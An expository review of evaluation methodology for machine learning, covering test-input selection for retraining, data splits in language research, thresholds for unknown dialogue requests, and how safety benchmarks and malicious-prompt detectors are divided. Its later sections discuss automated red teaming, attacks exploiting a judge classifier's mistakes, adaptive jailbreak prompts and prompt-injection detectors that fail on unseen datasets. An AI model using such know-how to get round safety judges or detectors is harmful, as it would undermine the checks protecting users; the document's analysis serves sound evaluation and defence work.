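When Weiss and Tonella repeated the original DeepGini study, they divided each test set into an active split, from which the methods select inputs, and an evaluation split, which provides the final score. They ran the experiment with ID inputs only and with a mixture of ID and corrupted inputs. Each method selected 20% of the active split in the ID experiment and 10% in the mixed one. The mixed set is twice as large, so both experiments retrain on the same number of selected inputs.

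They also added a comparison with random selection, which the original study lacked. Any new labelled data may help a network, so only the gain over random selection shows that a selection method works. The table gives average results on the mixed evaluation splits, and its last five rows show the difference from random selection in percentage points.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
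|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before retraining | 93.68% | 72.17% | 64.74% | 80.28% |
| Accuracy with random selection | 95.52% | 75.20% | 65.66% | 81.45% |
| DeepGini | +0.89 | +1.30 | +0.57 | +0.37 |
| 1 minus the highest probability | +0.90 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.38 |
| Dropout uncertainty | +1.22 | +1.53 | not tested | +0.35 |
| DSA | +0.80 | +1.41 | +0.38 | +0.48 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.86 | −0.62 | −0.03 | −0.78 |

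The coverage method in the last row raised accuracy on all four datasets, but random selection raised it more on each one. Without that baseline, the coverage method would have looked useful. With only ID inputs, retraining barely changed accuracy. On MNIST, random selection left it at 99.15%, and DeepGini added 0.07 points.

The best methods beat random selection by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Memorising 300 errors in a test set of 10,000 would add 3.0 points, so scoring on the whole pool could produce a larger difference than the one these experiments are meant to measure.

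DeepGini lost to DSA by only 0.11 points on the film reviews, though Weiss and Tonella describe this as a clear defeat. The reviews have only two classes, so DeepGini, the highest-probability rule and two other uncertainty rules all select the same ones. Yet in the same table, their gains over random selection range from 0.31 to 0.38 points on the mixed reviews and from 0.17 to 0.29 on the unaltered ones. Retraining alone can evidently produce chance differences of about a tenth of a point, about as large as DSA's lead, even after averaging over 100 networks. However, a second surprise method gained 0.47 points on the mixed reviews, which is some evidence that DSA's lead is real. Over all the datasets together, the differences between DSA and the simple uncertainty rules were not significant.

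Weiss and Tonella also retrained networks on selected ID inputs and tested them on the mixture, then retrained on inputs selected from the mixture and tested on ID data. This matters to users whose pool of inputs differs from what the network will later receive, for instance because people mostly collected unusual inputs. The detailed results are in the study's replication package, not in the paper.

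### What happens when the share of OOD inputs changes?

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, varied the share of OOD inputs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They built the data like this:

1. They split the original dataset into a training set, ID candidates for selection and an ID test set.
2. They split the shifted data into OOD candidates and an OOD test set.
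3. For each of the 11 shares, they mixed a candidate set and a new test set in the same proportion. At 70%, for example, both are 70% OOD.
4. Each method selected 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the candidates, and they scored the retrained network on the new test set and on the original ID test set.

The image experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two networks per dataset and eight alterations. Six alterations were ordinary, such as rotation and brightness, and two were attacks. With four budgets, this gives 3 × 2 × 8 × 4 = 192 cases for each share. The table shows how often each method gave the highest accuracy on the new test set.

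| Share of OOD inputs | Random | Cross-entropy sampling | DSA | MCP | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 47 | 21 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 70% | 64 | 37 | 21 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 29 | 22 | 33 | 45 | 40 | 23 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 18 | 60 | 58 | 37 |
| 10% | 7 | 6 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 71 |
| 0% | 18 | 25 | 19 | 42 | 47 | 41 |

Random selection performed best most often when at least 70% of the inputs were out-of-distribution (OOD), and uncertainty methods did when few were. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network facing mostly unfamiliar data learns more from a representative sample than from the inputs on which its predictions are least certain. Uncertainty methods also selected inputs much less evenly across classes. When most inputs are familiar, the uncertain ones include many of the few OOD inputs, so retraining on them gives the network examples its training data lacked.

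Counting wins ignores how large each win was. It also penalises similar methods, since DeepGini and entropy often choose nearly the same inputs and so split the wins. The counts also vary by dataset; with only OOD inputs, random selection won 74 of 128 cases on the two simpler datasets but only 16 of 64 on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy sampling won 15 and DeepGini 14.

Hu and colleagues designed DAT in response to these results. It first uses an OOD detector to divide the candidates into ID and OOD inputs. It then uses DeepGini to select uncertain inputs from the ID part. For the OOD part, it draws 1,000 random sets and keeps the one whose class proportions best match those of the test set. In the same image experiments, DAT performed best in an average of 61 of the 192 cases for each share, compared with 26 for MCP, the next best method.

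This comparison gives DAT information that its rivals lack. DAT matches the class proportions using the old network's predictions on the test set. This needs no test labels, but the test inputs still influence the selection. For images, the detector trains on the same eight alterations that appear in the test, applied to different photographs. The threshold that limits the number of ID inputs was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the image dataset. Hu and colleagues found in experiments that low values worked better, but they do not mention using separate validation data to choose the threshold.

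The experiment on wildlife photographs shows how much data such a method can require. Hu and colleagues randomly divided 42,791 OOD photographs into 20,000 for training the detector, 10,000 for the candidate set and 12,791 for the test set. DAT beat random selection by 1.61 points on average, but random selection doesn't need the 20,000 photographs used to train the detector. The random division also undoes the separation of cameras in WILDS, so the test measures performance on new pictures from familiar cameras.

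### New data alone, or old and new together?

Retraining on the selected inputs alone is faster, but the network may forget what it learned earlier. Hu and colleagues measured this by scoring every network on both test sets. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the methods selected 10% of the candidates.

| Share of OOD inputs | New test set: selected only | New test set: old and selected | Original test set: selected only | Original test set: old and selected |
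|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +29.7 | +25.9 | −27.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +7.9 | +10.9 | −8.1 | +0.4 |
| 0% | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.7 |

When all the candidates were OOD, retraining on the selected inputs alone gave better results on the new test set but lost 27 points on the original data, which a researcher who checked only the new test set would miss. Training on old and new data together did better on the original test set in 512 of 550 comparisons.

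Zhang, Wang and colleagues adopted that approach for digits and film reviews, and compared both approaches on steering angles and Android apps. For steering angles, accuracy means one minus the root-mean-square error. Retraining on old and new data together improved it by 3.72 points on average, 2.06 more than retraining on the selected inputs alone. A summary in the paper gives the difference as 3.06, but the detailed results support 2.06. The whole advantage comes from the adversarial pool, where accuracy rose 27.9 points with the combined data and 7.9 with the selected inputs alone. Over the other seven pools, the selected inputs alone did better by half a point on average.

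For Android apps, retraining on the selected inputs alone gave better results than combining them with the old data in 25 of 28 cases, by 0.95 points on average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because each app is represented as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, about 99% of them zeros, so a small new pattern can change the model's answer, and the old data would obscure that pattern.

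The same Android experiments also show that this approach can lower accuracy substantially. The reported results for individual methods match retraining on the selected inputs alone. On the two pools that mix in apps from 2018 or 2019, the network had misclassified almost every app that DSA selected, and retraining lowered accuracy on the remainder by 23.3 and 27.9 points. Random selection raised it by 0.6 and 0.8 points. Limits on the possible gain cannot explain these losses. More likely, the network lost its ability to classify ordinary apps because it was retrained almost entirely on its own mistakes. DSA's average change over the 22 classification settings is −0.28 points, the worst of all the methods, but would be about +2.3 without these two pools.

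## How are such test sets divided for text and language models?

Near-copies are harder to find in text than in images. A foggy photograph can be traced to its original, but two prompts may be paraphrases of each other or come from the same template without any record of the connection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, Fomin (2026) found two public collections that shared the same instructions for guarding a password. Fomin merged the two collections so that they would stay on the same side of any split.

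It is also hard to establish that a text is out-of-distribution for a large language model, because developers often don't disclose the training data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation, most of them about language, and points out that undisclosed training data makes it hard to tell memorisation from generalisation. One check compares the probabilities a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders. A model that has memorised the file should assign a higher probability to the published order, but the check won't detect training on paraphrases. In practice, "out-of-distribution" often means only that the text differs from the data researchers used for their own training or tuning.

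### Random, standard and hard splits

Language researchers often use a standard split, which divides a dataset into the same portions in every paper. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested whether systems keep their rankings when the split changes. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on, on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger labelled 97.35% of words correctly and the LAPOS tagger 97.22%, a statistically significant difference.

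They then drew 20 random splits. The Stanford tagger was significantly better on only one of them, and on none when they used OntoNotes, a re-annotated subset of the articles. They conclude that a lead on the standard split can be due to how that split happens to divide the data.

The Treebank result is weaker than it sounds. Gorman and Bedrick corrected for 20 comparisons, which makes significance harder to reach, and the Stanford tagger scored lower on only two of the 20 splits. On OntoNotes it scored lower on 14, so the new annotations may have mattered more than the new splits.

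Shuffling sentences also leaks information between the training and test portions. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test portion. A random split would spread that article's sentences across both portions, and Gorman and Bedrick suggest this is why accuracy was slightly higher on random splits.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of split against newly sampled text on seven tasks. One split put the longest sentences in the test portion. Another picked a random sentence and put its nearest neighbours in the test portion, so that the test text differed from the training text. They call this second split adversarial, although it alters no sentences.

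Their score is r = (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the system's performance and b is that of a simple baseline. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, a system with 90% accuracy has r = 0.8. The results for six of the tasks were:

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Nearest neighbours | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
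| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits were too optimistic on all seven tasks, splits by length on five, and nearest-neighbour splits on four. The mean squared gap from the new samples was 0.030 for random splits and 0.011 for nearest-neighbour splits. (The paper gives 0.179 for standard splits, but its own figures work out at 0.050.)

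The ranking of systems also changed. The tagger's last layer chooses the tags of a sentence jointly. Removing this layer lowered the tagger's score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it significantly on the new sample, from 0.927 to 0.930.

Søgaard and colleagues regard the new samples as text that any user would expect the systems to handle. But the tagger's new sample came from the Xinhua news agency, not the *Wall Street Journal*. A random split estimates performance on more *Journal* articles, not on text from Xinhua.

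*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) supports this reading. It covers programs that divide words into meaningful parts in 19 languages. Random splits better predicted the programs' scores on new test words drawn at random, while adversarial splits better predicted their scores on new words chosen to be unlike the rest. For the latter, the average error in predicted F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) was 0.09 with adversarial splits and 0.15 with random splits.

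Dhar and colleagues conclude that no split is right for every purpose. A split by date is a natural choice for a system that will process next year's news.

Szymański and Gorman (2020) propose cross-validating systems on several datasets and using a statistical model to estimate how likely one system is to outperform another or be practically equivalent to it. This accounts for chance differences between splits, but the estimate still depends on whether the datasets represent the text a user will have.

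None of these splits prevents researchers from overusing the test portion. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, sampled papers from a leading conference. Half of the 2010 papers evaluated fewer than four new models on the test data, but only a quarter of the 2020 papers did. Neural networks probably contributed to this increase in test use, because researchers now use the validation portion to pick a checkpoint in every training run. This makes the validation scores too optimistic for comparing versions of a model, so researchers compare the versions on the test portion instead.

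van der Goot proposes a fourth portion, called the tune split, for picking checkpoints. The validation portion then serves to compare versions, and the test portion confirms the result. In an experiment with two parsers, which analyse the grammar of sentences, and nine datasets, the extra portion changed the chosen hyperparameters in 15 of 18 cases but never changed the test accuracy significantly. Its benefit is more trustworthy validation scores, not better models.

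### Thresholds for unknown requests in dialogue

A dialogue system for a bank sorts requests into known intents, such as reporting a lost card, and should flag requests that fit none of them. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, tested four out-of-distribution detectors on seven datasets of this kind. They first used the same validation requests with known intents to tune the intent classifier and to set the detector's threshold. They then held out a third of those requests for the threshold alone.

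The table gives results for two datasets. Accuracy counts a known request as correct if the model assigns it the right intent, and an unknown request as correct if the detector flags it. The AUROC values are from the first arrangement and hardly changed in the second.

| Dataset and detector | AUROC | Accuracy, shared validation requests | Accuracy, separate requests for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
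| CLINC, plain confidence | 96.5% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| CLINC, Mahalanobis distance | 97.6% | 83.7% | 92.1% |
| CLINC, cosine similarity | 97.4% | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BANK77OOS, plain confidence | 90.6% | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| BANK77OOS, Mahalanobis distance | 94.2% | 71.6% | 83.4% |
| BANK77OOS, cosine similarity | 93.5% | 52.5% | 83.1% |

The two detectors based on distance or similarity ranked requests best but had the worst accuracy when the validation requests were shared. BANK77OOS has 2,000 known and 2,080 unknown test requests. The cosine detector must have flagged nearly all of them as unknown, because flagging every request would give 51.0% accuracy.

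Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted to the validation requests, so these looked more familiar than new requests with known intents. A threshold that suits the validation requests is then too strict for new ones. On CLINC, the Mahalanobis scores of requests with known intents were distributed differently in the validation and test portions, while the distribution for the held-out third almost exactly matched that of the test portion.

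Classifier overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because plain confidence comes from the same classifier and its AUROC on CLINC was about the same on validation and test requests (96.2% and 96.5%). The cosine detector scores a request by its closest match among the validation requests. If a validation request stays in that reference set while the threshold is chosen, it matches itself with a similarity of 1. Suppose unknown requests reach at most 0.80 and new known requests about 0.95. A threshold of 0.98 would separate the validation data perfectly but flag every new request as unknown, even though the ranking, and so the AUROC, would still be perfect. The cosine detector's validation AUROC was 100.0% on all seven datasets, which is consistent with validation requests matching themselves.

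The division also affected which kind of method scored best. On OOSBANK, another banking dataset, a method that learns a boundary around each intent reached 86.0% accuracy. The Mahalanobis detector scored 10.6 points lower than that method with shared validation requests and 5.0 points higher with separate ones.

### How safety benchmarks divide harmful requests

*HarmBench* (2024) tests automated red teaming, in which programs search for prompts that make a language model produce harmful output. It divides its data by behaviour, a description of one kind of harmful output, rather than by individual prompt. The 100 validation behaviours and 410 test behaviours were sampled to cover the same categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation. Researchers may develop attacks and defences on the validation behaviours but must keep the test behaviours for the final score. One reason is that a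 method is no longer automated if someone adjusts it by hand for each behaviour.

Development and testing also need separate classifiers to judge the outputs. Some earlier red-teaming methods used the same classifier to guide their search and to compute their score, so they could exploit its mistakes. *HarmBench* therefore provides a validation classifier, which methods may query without limit, and a different test classifier for the score.

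The two classifiers are less independent than this suggests. On about 600 outputs labelled by people, the test classifier made 41 errors and the validation classifier made 51, with 26 in common. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only three or four. The overlap may arise because the validation classifier learned from half of the test classifier's training examples. A method that exploits the validation classifier's mistakes could therefore still gain an unfair advantage on the test.

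AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots by how often they respond unsafely to prompts in 12 hazard categories. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe two sets of 12,000 English prompts drawn at random from one pool, a practice set for developers and a hidden official set for grading. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists four tests:

| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | Results may be published |
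|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under licence | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

The rules on tuning are not entirely clear. MLCommons invites developers to use the offline practice test repeatedly while aligning a system, but Ghosh and colleagues report that the licence prohibits training on the sample prompts. Developers can follow both rules by using practice scores to guide alignment and keeping the prompts out of the training data. They are also not allowed to tune a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics. MLCommons itself trained the private evaluator on responses to practice prompts.

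Hiding the official prompts stops developers from downloading them and training on the answers. It is less effective against leaks during testing, because a developer whose servers run the system under test could record every prompt. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a possible failure. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set, and a system that did much better on old prompts than on new ones would be suspect.

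Reserve prompts cannot reveal that a system has adapted to the benchmark's general style. Three main suppliers wrote the prompts and were allowed to submit variants of one original, so a random draw can put related prompts in both the practice and official sets. The official test is therefore a form of within-source validation. MLCommons describes the online practice test as a very close approximation to the official one, which helps developers but also means that the official score provides little evidence of how a system handles other kinds of prompts.

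The benchmark also leaves out expert users who adapt their prompts to a particular system. Ghosh and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which adapting prompts this way raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

Even 12,000 prompts can be too few when failures are rare. The top grade requires at most 0.1% unsafe responses, or at most one in a category of 1,000 prompts. If each response is independently unsafe with probability 0.1%, a system has a 26% chance of giving two or more unsafe responses and so missing the top grade in that category. A system with twice that failure rate has a 41% chance of getting the top grade there.

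### Leaving out a whole dataset of prompts

Fomin trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The main classifier is linear and takes as input a language model's internal activations on each prompt. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, with a version that holds out one dataset at a time for testing.

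With the model Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out. Over four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Ordinary cross-validation made the four look almost identical, with AUROCs from 0.996 to 0.999, but leaving datasets out spread them from 0.829 to 0.920. The next table shows accuracy for the six datasets that have an official test portion:

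| Dataset | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and the deepset test has only 116 prompts, so its small gap could be chance.

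Image detectors that learn to recognise a dataset show the same kind of gap. The shortcut is especially easy with these prompt collections because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, such as ordinary office emails. A classifier that recognises the format of an email can label the whole email dataset correctly without learning anything about attacks. Fomin found that a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same activations.

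The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets don't fully explain it. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but this changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including a domain generalisation method and several ways of reweighting the data, failed to close it.

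Part of the gap may be a threshold problem like the one in dialogue. Each left-out dataset has its own classifier, and the pooled AUROC compares scores from different classifiers as if they were on one scale. If one classifier gives consistently higher scores than another, the pooled ranking is worse even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between the left-out datasets, which makes this explanation plausible.

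A single left-out dataset can also be misleading. When a dataset called InjecAgent was left out, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. To test this kind of detector, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) splits a pool of three datasets into training, validation and test portions, then adds several test sets from other datasets. One added test set pairs attacks with harmless prompts that resemble them, and another has no deliberate lookalikes. Comparing results on the two can show whether a detector raises false alarms because of suspicious wording or has trouble with new data in general.

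As with the foggy pictures in LAION, the language models may already have seen some of the left-out prompts, because Fomin's datasets are public.
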